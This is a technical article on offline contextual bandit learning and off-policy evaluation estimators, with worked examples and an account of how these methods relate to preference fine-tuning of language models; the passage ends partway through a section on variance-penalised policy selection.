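# Offline contextual bandit learning and its use in fine-tuning language models

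## Learning from records of past choices

Offline contextual bandit learning is a branch of machine learning and statistics that uses records of past decisions to find better decision rules. The records might be of the articles a news site showed and the clicks that followed, or of a hospital's treatments and its patients' recoveries. The methods estimate how well a different rule would have done, and select a better one, without testing it on new readers or patients. They may also be useful for language models, because developers fine-tune these models on records of responses and people's judgements of those responses. It is not yet settled how much of the older theory applies to language models.

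The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. A gambler in front of a row of machines sees only the payout of the machine she plays. In a contextual bandit, she also gets some information before each play, and the best machine may depend on it. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) note in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* that older papers call the same problem "bandits with side information" or "associative reinforcement learning".

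### The log, the policy and its value

For each decision, the system receives a context x, such as a reader's location and browsing history, chooses an action a, and observes a reward r for that action alone. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that logs every decision as four items, (x, a, r, p). The last is the propensity, the probability with which the system chose that action in that context. The system chooses partly at random, usually taking the action it currently estimates to be best and occasionally trying another, so each choice has a probability to record. The rule it uses to choose actions is called the logging policy, μ, so p = μ(a | x).

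Such a log is easy to spoil. Editors at MSN, Microsoft's news portal, sometimes overrode the algorithm's pick to lock a breaking story in place. Agarwal and colleagues observe that typical systems record only the override, so the algorithm's own choice and its propensity are lost.

A policy π is any rule that turns a context into probabilities over actions, π(a | x). Its value is the average reward it would earn if someone deployed it:

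V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a) ],

where r(x, a) is the mean reward of action a in context x and the average runs over the contexts that arrive. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, score a learned policy π̂ by its regret against some comparator policy π′, which is V(π′) − V(π̂). In work on online learning, regret usually means the losses that pile up while the learner is still experimenting. Here it is the shortfall of the finished policy.

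The running example has one context and two actions, A and B. The logging policy picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A succeeds 50% of the time and B 70% of the time, but nobody knows these rates beforehand. The logging policy's value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. Always choosing B has value 0.70, so the regret of keeping the logging policy is 0.18.

A thousand records from this policy would hold about 900 choices of A, with 450 successes, and 100 choices of B, with 70. Most of the successes therefore come from A, the worse action. A program trained to imitate the successful records would choose A about 87% of the time and have a value of 0.527, barely above the original policy's 0.52. Comparing the success rates of the two actions shows that B is better, but this works only because the example has a single context and plenty of records for both actions. When every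 reader or patient is different, almost no context comes up twice.

### What sets the problem apart

In ordinary supervised learning, the data contain the right answer. Once a photograph is labelled "dog", a programmer can score any guess about it, including guesses no system has made. A bandit log doesn't allow this, because it records outcomes only for the actions the old system chose. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe such logs as biased as well as incomplete, since they over-represent the actions the old system favoured. More data do not always help. If the logging policy never chose B, a billion records of A would still leave B's success rate unknown.

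Bias in the records can also reverse a conclusion. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses a classic medical comparison of open surgery and a less invasive procedure for kidney stones, with 350 patients in each group. Surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and the other procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors had used it for most of the easier cases. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones. Applying the separate success rates to that mix gives about 83% for a policy of giving everyone surgery and 78% for a policy of giving everyone the other procedure, the reverse of the raw figures.

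That correction works only if stone size was the only thing that influenced the doctors' choice of treatment, and Bottou and colleagues warn that the dangerous influences are those nobody thought to record. Choosing treatments at random with known probabilities removes this problem, because the choice then cannot depend on a patient's hidden condition. This is why the log includes the propensity.

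An online bandit learner also gets partial feedback, but it can collect more data. If B seems promising and under-tested, the learner tries B more often and accepts some worse outcomes in the meantime. An offline learner can use only the data from choices the logging policy happened to try. However, it puts no one at risk, and it can reuse the same records to test each new idea.

In multi-step reinforcement learning, it is hard to tell which actions led to a reward. Each chess move changes the position from which the next move starts, so a player who wins after forty moves must work out which of them helped. Contextual bandits avoid this difficulty because each reward depends on a single action, and that action does not affect the next context.

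### Where the methods came from

Web companies had the strongest commercial reason to learn from records of past choices. The obvious way to test a change is a live experiment, or A/B test, in which a random share of users gets the new version. Bottou and colleagues, writing about advertising on Microsoft's search engine Bing, note that such a test requires fully implementing the change and typically takes a couple of months. Li and colleagues, who worked on news recommendation at Yahoo!, note that a bad version annoys real readers while the test runs.

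Logged data with propensities avoid much of this, because one record can inform the estimate for every policy that might have taken the recorded action. An A/B test, by contrast, has to divide its traffic among the candidate policies. Agarwal and colleagues cite a calculation in which the data needed for 21 A/B tests would be enough to evaluate a billion policies. They also report click gains of 25–30% in two live recommendation systems. But those systems kept experimenting and retraining on fresh traffic, so the gains are evidence for the whole cycle of exploring, logging and learning, and only indirectly for learning from a fixed log.

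The same problem arises in medicine and economics. Doctors do not assign treatments at random, and no one records the probability with which a doctor chose a treatment. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) therefore develops methods for cases where these probabilities are unknown. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) also starts from records that show each patient's outcome either with treatment or without it, but not both, and from the premise that existing practice may not be the best. *Learning Individualized Treatment Rules with Estimated Translated Inverse Propensity Score* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses health records to learn a policy for giving intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and reports that the policy outperformed the physicians. That finding depends on the accuracy of offline estimates,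 because no patient was treated under the new policy.

### A language model as a policy

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It produces a response by sampling one token after another. This makes it a policy in the sense above, with the prompt x as the context and the whole response, usually written y, as the action.

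| | News site | Hospital | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | reader's history | patient's record | prompt |
| Action | article on display | treatment | whole response |
| Logging policy | the site's randomised rule | physicians' practice | the model that wrote the response |
| Propensity | in the log | unknown, needs estimating | computable from that model |
| Reward | click | recovery | rating |

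Machine translation researchers took this view before chatbots existed. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) recounts how they treated a full translated sentence as a single action and learned from sparse user feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a model on people's judgements, now treats a model's full response the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, calls its training set-up "a bandit environment". The model receives a prompt, gives an answer and gets a score, and then the episode ends.

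*Back to Basics* (2024) argues that nothing is lost by treating a whole response as one action, even though each token could count as a separate action. Its reasoning is that the steps have no dynamics worth learning, since the next state is just the old text plus the new token, and that quality is judged only at the end. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out a drawback, which is that a single reward for the whole response doesn't show the learner which sentence earned it.

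Treating fine-tuning as a contextual bandit problem assumes that prompts come from a dataset and that one response does not determine the next prompt, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In a long conversation, or when a model acts as an agent and calls software tools, the response affects what comes next, so the problem becomes multi-step again.

Within that boundary a language model has an advantage over a hospital. The probability of a response of n tokens is the product of its token probabilities,

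π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

and anyone who holds the model and knows its sampling settings can compute it. The trouble is its size. If each of 200 tokens had probability 0.9, the response as a whole would have probability 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than one in a billion. The number of possible actions is just as extreme: *REBEL* (2024) notes that it grows exponentially with length, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different responses of 200 tokens.

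A mild form of this problem arises in online advertising. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released a log of 103 million banner advertisements from Criteo, each showing one to six products. The logging policy filled the slots one after another at random, so a banner's propensity p was a product over slots. A response's propensity is likewise a product over tokens, and a paragraph of text has a hundred tokens or more. Estimators that correct for the logging policy divide by p, and the average of 1/p rose from about 12 for one-slot banners to about 3.5 billion for six-slot banners. Lefortier and colleagues limited their benchmark of learning algorithms to one-slot banners.

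### Ratings, comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Records of language-model behaviour come in two forms. In the first, a person reacts to a single response, perhaps with a thumbs-up or a score. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) points out that deployed systems collect such feedback during ordinary use, and that it is strictly bandit feedback because it exists only for the text the user saw. In the second form, the preference pair, a person compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, so the record shows which response was preferred but has no score for either.

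To get from comparisons to rewards, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 raises that to 95%. Using probabilities allows for disagreement among labellers. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Developers fit a reward model, generally a neural network, by choosing the rewards that make the recorded preferences most probable.

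Comparisons, though, can show that one response is better than another without showing whether either is good. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference. Rewards of 0.5 and 0.7 therefore fit the same comparisons as rewards of 0.1 and 0.3.

The duelling bandit is bandit theory's version of learning from comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues distinguish it from preference fine-tuning because the duelling learner receives labels as it learns, whereas a language model usually learns from a fixed batch of them.

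### The KL-penalised objective

With a reward model in hand, a developer could train the language model to maximise the predicted reward and nothing else. The reward model is reliable only for text resembling what people judged, however, and unrestrained training drifts away from such text. The standard objective therefore charges the model for moving:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],

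with responses y drawn from π in both averages. The reference policy π_ref is the model from which fine-tuning starts, normally one that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours responses that π_ref finds unlikely. The constant β sets the price.

Rafailov and colleagues restate a known solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the running example, suppose the logging policy is the reference and the success rates are known exactly. With β = 1, the chance of choosing B rises only from 10% to 12%. It rises to 45% with β = 0.1 and to 86% with β = 0.05. The penalty does not depend on how much data the log contains about B, so these percentages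 would be the same with ten trials of B or ten million.

### The open question

Preference training is already offline in the sense that it learns from human judgments recorded earlier. In the InstructGPT recipe, the model writes new responses during reinforcement learning, but a reward model fitted to earlier comparisons scores them, and no person judges them unless the developers collect another round. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the recorded pairs without generating new responses. Both use the data of an offline bandit problem but not most of the methods developed for it.

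A typical preference dataset stores the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not the propensities, which are the probabilities with which the old policy produced the responses. Theoretical work often assumes that π_ref generated the responses, as *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) does in its formal set-up. This assumption holds less strictly in practice. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from its supervised models but partly from later ones, and when Rafailov and colleagues have no access to the model behind a dataset, they train a stand-in on the preferred responses. The objective also lacks importance weights, which use propensities to correct for the old policy's uneven sampling of responses. The ratio π/π_ref does appear in the objective, but as a measure of distance.

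Pessimism means lowering a policy's estimated value where the data contain little information about it. The KL penalty looks like a form of pessimism and discourages some of the same behaviour. Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak to serve this purpose, and that the usual methods therefore lack the best guarantee in offline learning theory, which requires the records to cover only the policy one hopes to match.

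Restoring the missing parts might still achieve little. Weights that are unreliable for a six-slot banner may be useless for a page of prose, and a developer can often sample fresh responses and have them judged. Lambert reports that methods built on reinforcement learning continue to win out over simpler alternatives such as DPO. Language-model researchers interested in bandits also tend to focus on live decisions. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) covers more than a hundred papers, and the uses it describes are largely online, such as choosing a prompt or a tool while the system runs.

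But new human judgements are expensive to collect, even though models can generate new text cheaply. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026, while a label from another AI model costs less than a cent. It therefore matters in practice whether a model trained with propensities, weights or pessimism reaches a higher true value than one trained on the same fixed records without them, and whether anyone can guarantee this before deploying it.

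## Estimating how a new policy would have done

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a new policy using records from the old policy it might replace. Given n records (xᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, pᵢ) from the logging policy μ, the goal is to estimate V(π), the value of a different policy π. One approach predicts the missing outcomes with a model of the reward, and another reweights the outcomes in the log. Most later estimators improve or combine these two approaches.

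In the running example, we evaluate the policy "always B", which has a true value of 0.70. The log holds 1,000 records from a logging policy that chose B with probability 0.1.

### Predicting the missing rewards

The direct method fits a model r̂(x, a) to the records, usually by regression, and then averages the predicted reward of the actions π would take:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a).

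The direct method needs no propensities, and its estimates vary little from one log to another, but they can be biased. If the model puts B's success rate at 0.6, the direct method gives 0.60, and more records will help only if they change the model. Counting successes would avoid this in the running example, but with thousands of context features the analyst has to assume a form for the model, such as a linear one, and that form may be wrong. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) points out that the fitting also ignores π. The model may therefore be accurate mainly for actions that the old policy favoured and the new one would rarely take.

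Dudík and colleagues measured the problem on nine public classification datasets. They turned each dataset into a bandit log by drawing a random label for each item and revealing only whether it was right. Because the datasets include the correct label for every item, the researchers could check every estimate against the truth. The direct method, with a linear model, misjudged a classifier's error rate by 6 to 28 percentage points.

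### Weighting the recorded rewards

Inverse propensity weighting does without a reward model. It multiplies each recorded reward by the importance weight wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ and averages the results:

V̂_IPW = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ.

In the example, each record of B has weight 1/0.1 = 10, because the new policy always chooses B and the old policy chose it with probability 0.1. Records of A have weight 0. If 100 of the log's 1,000 records are of B, and 70 of those are successes, the estimate is 10 × 70 / 1,000 = 0.70.

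The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many logs. The proof takes two lines:

E[ w r ] = E[ Σₐ μ(a | x) × (π(a | x) / μ(a | x)) × r(x, a) ]

= E[ Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a) ] = V(π).

The logging policy's probabilities cancel, however the reward depends on the context and action. On the classification datasets used by Dudík and colleagues, this estimator's bias never exceeded 0.006.

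A single log can still give a poor estimate. The records are independent, so the variance of the average is the variance of one term divided by n:

Var(V̂_IPW) = (1/n) ( E[ w² r² ] − V(π)² ).

For "always B", the product w r equals 10 with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and is otherwise 0. Its mean square is 7, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.49, leaves a variance of 6.51. Dividing by the 1,000 records and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.081. A thousand fresh trials of B would give a standard error of 0.014, and the log would need 31,000 records to match that.

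Because w is squared, a large weight can make the standard error very large. If the logging policy had chosen B once in a thousand times, the weight would be 1,000 and the standard error 0.84, which is more than the value being estimated. Whole texts have propensities far smaller than one in a thousand.

Of the variance of 6.51, 2.10 comes from chance in whether B succeeded and 4.41 from chance in how often the logging policy chose B. For example, in a log with 110 records of B and 77 successes, B still succeeded exactly 70% of the time, but the weighted estimate is 0.77.

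### Clipping and self-normalisation

Clipping replaces each weight w with min(w, M), where M is a cap the analyst sets. This keeps any single record from dominating the average, so the variance falls. It also biases the estimate, because the cancellation in the proof fails for every record whose weight exceeds M. With M = 5 in the example, the standard error halves to 0.040, but the estimate also halves, to about 0.35. This is below the logging policy's value of 0.52, so the new policy wrongly appears worse than the logging policy.

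This case is extreme because every record of B has a weight above the cap. Clipping does less harm when only a few records do. Swaminathan and Joachims recommend choosing M by validation on held-out data and warn that a cap low enough to clip every weight gives all policies the same estimate.

Self-normalisation deals with the luck in how often each action turns up. By the same cancellation as before, the weights have an expected value of exactly 1. In the log with 110 records of B they average 1.1, which shows that B is over-represented. The remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

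V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

This gives 770 / 1,100 = 0.70.

Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, describe two problems with plain weighting that self-normalising removes. First, a plain weighted estimate can fall outside the range of possible rewards. For example, in a log of ten records, two successful choices of B would give "always B" a success rate of 200%. Second, the estimate can shift by the wrong amount when a constant is added to every reward. Adding 1 to each reward should raise the estimate by 1, but in the log with 110 records of B it raises it by 1.1. The self-normalised estimate always lies between the lowest and highest recorded rewards, and it shifts by exactly the constant added.

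In exchange, the estimator is biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows. With only one record of B it returns that record's reward, and with none it is undefined. Swaminathan and Joachims proposed it mainly for training, where a search for the policy with the highest estimate can otherwise exploit fluctuations in the sum of the weights.

Estimating the propensities from the log can have a similar effect, even when the true ones are known. In the log with 110 records of B, the observed frequency of B is 0.11. Using that in place of 0.1 gives 77 / (0.11 × 1,000) = 0.70. In *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback*, Narita, Yasui and Yata (2019) prove that in large samples, using good estimates of the propensities gives the lowest variance of any estimator in a broad class, and that using the true propensities generally gives a higher variance. From the logs of CyberAgent,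 a Japanese advertising company, they estimated that a new policy for choosing advertisement designs would raise the click rate by 10–15%, a statistically significant gain. When they used the true propensities in the same estimator, the confidence intervals were wider and the gain was not statistically significant.

### How many records a weighted log is worth

The variance of the self-normalised estimate is approximately

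Σᵢ wᵢ² (rᵢ − V̂_SN)² / (Σᵢ wᵢ)².

Suppose that the spread of the rewards has nothing to do with the weights. The squared deviation can then give way to a single reward variance σ², and the expression becomes σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². A sample of n_eff fresh trials of the new policy would have variance σ² / n_eff. Setting the two equal, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) does, gives the effective sample size:

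n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

For the log with 100 records of B, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (100 × 10²) = 100. The 900 records of A contain no information about B, so the 1,000 records are as informative as 100 fresh trials of B, with a standard error of 0.046. Plain weighting on the same log has a standard error of 0.081, about what 32 fresh trials would give.

Unequal weights can make the effective sample size far smaller than the number of records. If 999 records have weight 1 and one has weight 500, the effective sample size is about 9.

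The formula is a rough guide. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) cautions that it leaves out the quantity being averaged, which may introduce a substantial error. The formula also depends only on the weights in the log, so if the logging policy never took a rare action with an enormous weight, the effective sample size will look larger than it should.

### Correcting a model with weights

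The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method's prediction and uses weighted records to correct its errors:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ ( rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) ) ].

Suppose again that the reward model puts B's success rate at 0.6, and take the log with 110 records of B. The model predicts 66 successes in those records and the log contains 77, so the estimate is 0.6 + 10 × (77 − 66) / 1,000 = 0.71. The ten extra records of B add 0.01 to the estimate, compared with 0.07 under plain weighting, because the weights multiply only the difference between the actual and predicted rewards.

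| Estimator for "always B" | Log with 110 records of B | Average over many logs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method, model fixed at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.081 |
| Weights clipped at 5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.040 |
| Self-normalised | 0.70 | about 0.70 | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, same model | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.047 |

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are correct. Dudík and colleagues write Δ for the error of the reward model and δ = 1 − p/p̂ for the relative error of the propensities, where p̂ is the value the analyst uses and p is the true one. The bias of the direct method is the average of Δ, and the bias of inverse propensity weighting is, apart from its sign, the average of r(x, a) × δ. The bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average of the product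 Δ × δ.

When both errors are moderate, their product is small. If B's propensity is recorded as 0.125 but was really 0.1, δ is 0.2. Plain weighting then averages 0.56 and the direct method 0.60, while the doubly robust estimate averages 0.68. But a large error in the propensity can make the doubly robust estimate worse than the direct method. If the propensity is recorded as 0.02, δ is −4 and the doubly robust estimate averages 1.10, much further from the truth than the direct method's 0.60.

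On the nine classification datasets, where the propensities were exact, the doubly robust estimator had a lower typical error than plain weighting on seven, tied on one and was slightly worse on one. On the largest dataset, 20,000 images of printed capital letters, the root mean squared error was 0.030 for doubly robust, 0.049 for weighting and 0.213 for the direct method. Dudík and colleagues also estimated the average number of visits to a web portal from deliberately skewed samples of its users, and the doubly robust estimator's error was on average 13.6% lower than that of weighting.

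These results assume that the analyst fits the model on one set of records and corrects it on another. A flexible model can memorise the rewards it was fitted to, so its errors on those records are near zero and the weights have almost nothing to correct. To prevent this, analysts usually split the log in two, fit the model on one half and apply the estimator to the other, then swap the halves and average the two results.

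Doubly robust estimation has become the usual choice, and *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) recommends it especially for small samples. Its advantage is less clear when the logging policy changed as it learned. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) finds that a simple weighted estimator competes well with doubly robust ones on such logs and is sometimes more stable, because a reward model fitted to shifting data can be unstable. Researchers have also adapted doubly robust estimation to preference pairs.

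### Switching between model and weights

Even with a perfect reward model, the doubly robust estimator has one remaining source of variance, because individual rewards are noisy and the weights multiply that noise. In the example, a model that predicted B's success rate exactly would still leave a variance of 2.10 per record, down from 6.51.

Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, therefore drop the weights where they are large. Their SWITCH estimator uses weighted rewards for actions whose weight is at most a threshold τ, and the reward model for all others:

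V̂_SWITCH = (1/n) Σᵢ [ wᵢ rᵢ 1(wᵢ ≤ τ) + Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) 1(w(xᵢ, a) > τ) ],

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. With τ = 0 this is the direct method, and with a very large τ it is inverse propensity weighting. A variant called SWITCH-DR uses the doubly robust estimator for the actions with small weights. Clipping also limits large weights, but it leaves a gap in the estimate where SWITCH puts a prediction.

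The threshold τ has to be chosen from the data. Wang and colleagues choose the value that minimises the estimated variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. The bound assumes that the model is as wrong as it could be, so the rule is cautious about switching to it. For "always B", switching to the model removes the variance but risks a squared bias of up to 1, while keeping the weights gives a variance of 6.51/n. The rule would therefore switch only if the log had about six records or fewer. For problems with a single context, *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that the best version of the switch also uses only the weights once the log is large enough.

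Wang and colleagues tested the method on ten classification datasets, converted into bandit logs much as before. SWITCH-DR did better overall than weighting, clipping, the direct method and doubly robust estimation, and some of the squared errors differed by several orders of magnitude. Its advantage grew when they replaced half the rewards with coin tosses, as expected from the argument about noise.

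They also prove a limit on what any estimator can achieve. Suppose that contexts almost never repeat and that nobody has a reward model known to converge on the truth. Then no estimator can guarantee a mean squared error better than a constant multiple of

(1/n) ( E[ w² σ² ] + E[ w² R² ] ),

where σ² is the variance of the reward for a given context and action, and R is the largest average reward it might have. Inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator already match this, apart from the constant. With a single context the second term vanishes, which is why simply counting B's successes beats weighting in the running example. In problems with rich contexts, then, a large improvement over plain weighting has to come from a reward model that happens to be good, and the worst-case theory cannot promise one.

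### When a few products dominate

Variance is a poor measure of reliability if it is infinite. This can happen when w r has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but not rare enough for the average of their squares to settle down. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, propose an estimator for such data:

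V̂_LSE = (1/λ) log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(λ wᵢ rᵢ) ), with λ < 0.

Because λ is negative, exp(λ w r) approaches zero as w r grows, so an enormous value of w r has hardly more influence than a large one. As λ approaches zero, the estimate approaches the one from inverse propensity weighting. Otherwise, it is lower. For the log with 100 records of B, the estimate is 0.67 with λ = −0.01 and 0.45 with λ = −0.1.

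Behnamnia and colleagues compared nine estimators on simulated data with one context, a continuous range of actions and a reward that grows without limit. Each of 10,000 runs used 1,000 records. In the setting with the heavier tail, the new log-sum-exponential estimator had a mean squared error of 0.67. The next lowest was 0.78, from a method called logarithmic smoothing, while self-normalised and clipped weighting both had errors of about 134. The gain came entirely from lower variance, since the new estimator's bias was 0.62, compared with less than 0.1 for those two.

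In another of their simulations, more data did not reduce this bias. They estimated the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution with a true mean of 1, keeping λ fixed at −0.1. The bias stayed near 0.16 whether they used 10 samples or 10,000. The analyst therefore has to move λ towards zero as the log grows, at a pace that depends on how heavy the tail is. The simulated rewards were deliberately extreme. Clicks and ratings have upper limits, so a heavy tail in such data can come only from the weights.

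### What the log must satisfy

All these calculations depend on three assumptions. Every action the new policy might take must have had some chance of appearing in the log. The propensities must be right. The recorded context must include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

The first assumption lets μ cancel in the proof. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) and many other papers call it positivity. If the logging policy never chose B, plain weighting values "always B" at zero however good B is, the self-normalised estimator divides zero by zero, and the direct method returns a guess. A logging policy that always takes the same action in a given context, such as a language model set to pick its most probable token every time, breaks the assumption for every other action.

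*Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) uses four large datasets of tutoring software logs to evaluate policies for choosing exercises. The context is an estimate of the student's proficiency, and the action is the difficulty of the next exercise. The reward is zero for a wrong answer; for a correct answer, it increases with the exercise's difficulty. On Pix, a platform for digital skills, every student began with the same exercise, so the researchers had to discard the first round.

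On a second dataset, Assistments2009, where difficulty varied only a little, they evaluated the policy that their reward model rated best. The direct method estimated its value at 0.787, compared with 0.641 for the old policy, but the self-normalised estimate was only 0.537. The reward model was also much less well calibrated on this dataset than on the others, and it predicted that harder exercises would bring gains, which the logged data did not show. Nobody taught students with the new policy, so its true value is unknown, but an analyst who had used only the direct method would have recommended it.

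Wrong propensities distort the weights. Suppose the log gives B's propensity as 0.1, but editors' overrides meant the system really showed B 20% of the time. The log would then hold about 200 records of B with 140 successes, and plain weighting would give a success rate of 140%. The self-normalised estimate would still be 0.70, because an error that multiplies every relevant weight by the same factor cancels out, but an error that varies with the context would not cancel. Checking the average weight can reveal some such errors, since it should be close to 1 and here would be 2.

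Girard and colleagues had to estimate their propensities, and they excluded three rounds of a programming course called RoboMission because their model of the old system's choices missed the actual difficulty by more than 19 points on a scale about 6 points long. On Pix, the old system changed so much over the 30 rounds that the estimators gave different values for its own final policy. The reference value was 1.981, plain weighting gave 1.781 and self-normalisation gave 2.171, so the weights averaged 0.82 (1.781 divided by 2.171). The early rounds contained few of the harder exercises that the final policy favoured, so their records had weights near zero. Plain weighting came out too low because it still counted those records in n, while self-normalisation came out too high because it in effect ignored them and relied on the high-scoring late rounds.

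An unmeasured confounder, a factor that influenced both action and outcome but is missing from the record, is harder to detect. Suppose A and B are treatments for a disease that is mild in half of the patients and severe in the rest. The doctors can see the severity but do not record it. B cures 80% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones, so giving everyone B would cure 55%. The doctors choose B for 16% of mild cases and 4% of severe ones. Of 1,000 patients, about 80 mild and 20 severe cases receive B, and 64 + 6 = 70 of them recover. The log is the same as before, with 100 records of B and 70 successes, and the overall propensity of 0.1 is correct for the recorded context. Weighting and counting successes both give 0.70, but the true value is 0.55.

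Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, express the difference in terms of the hidden factor u. Averaging the logged outcomes for action a in context x gives an average over p(u | x, a), the distribution of u among those who received a. A new policy would give a to everyone with context x, so its value depends on p(u | x). More records make the estimate more precise but don't remove this difference. Liao and colleagues explain that the new policy's value is generally impossible to recover without further assumptions or data. One remedy is an instrument, which affects the choice of action but influences the outcome only through that choice. Another is a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about u. Both require the analyst to know a good deal about how the data arose.

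Several estimators can agree and still be wrong, because confounding can shift them all in the same direction. Girard and colleagues report that on another dataset, Assistments2015, several estimators agreed that a learned policy would raise the reward by roughly a quarter, and they take this as strong evidence that the gain is real. But they also note that students may have chosen some exercises themselves, using knowledge of their own abilities that isn't in the logs. This could have confounded all the estimates, even though they agree.

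Randomised logging can make it possible to estimate how a new policy would have done, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes. A language model that samples its responses provides this kind of logging if the log keeps the full text the model received and the probabilities it sampled from.

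## Choosing a policy without being misled by noise

The estimators in the previous section evaluate one policy at a time. To learn a policy, an analyst applies an estimator to a class of candidate policies, Π, and selects one. Selecting the candidate with the highest estimate favours candidates with noisy estimates, because a noisy estimate is more likely to be far above the policy's true value by chance.

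Suppose that 20 rare actions replace B in the running example. Each has a propensity of 0.005 and a true success rate of 40%, while A still succeeds 50% of the time. A log of 1,000 records holds about five trials of each rare action. Each success has a weight of 200 and so adds 0.2 to that action's estimate, so three successes are enough to put a rare action above A. Each rare action has about a one-in-three chance of at least three successes, and in more than 99.9% of logs at least one of the 20 has that many. The best-looking one typically has five successes and an estimated value of 1.0, far above its true value of 0.4, even though the estimate for each action is unbiased.

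Self-normalising the weights does not solve this problem. Even if each rare action had exactly five trials, there would be an 84% chance that at least one action succeeded four or more times.

Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, give the standard guarantee for choosing the highest weighted estimate. Apart from constants and a term that shrinks faster, the regret is at most

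√( V_max · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where |Π| is the number of candidates, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and V_max is the largest variance of w r for any policy in the class. One bad policy with a very noisy estimate is enough to weaken the guarantee, even if the log covers the best policy well.

### Penalising variance

Swaminathan and Joachims proposed counterfactual risk minimisation as a remedy. They proved a bound that holds for every policy in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For rewards between 0 and 1 it reads

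V(π) ≥ V̂_M(π) − √( 18 S²(π) Q / n ) − 15 M Q / (n − 1).

Here V̂_M is the estimate with weights clipped at M, and S²(π) is the sample variance of the clipped products min(w, M) r. In Q = log(10 N/δ), N is the covering number, which measures how many meaningfully different policies the class contains.

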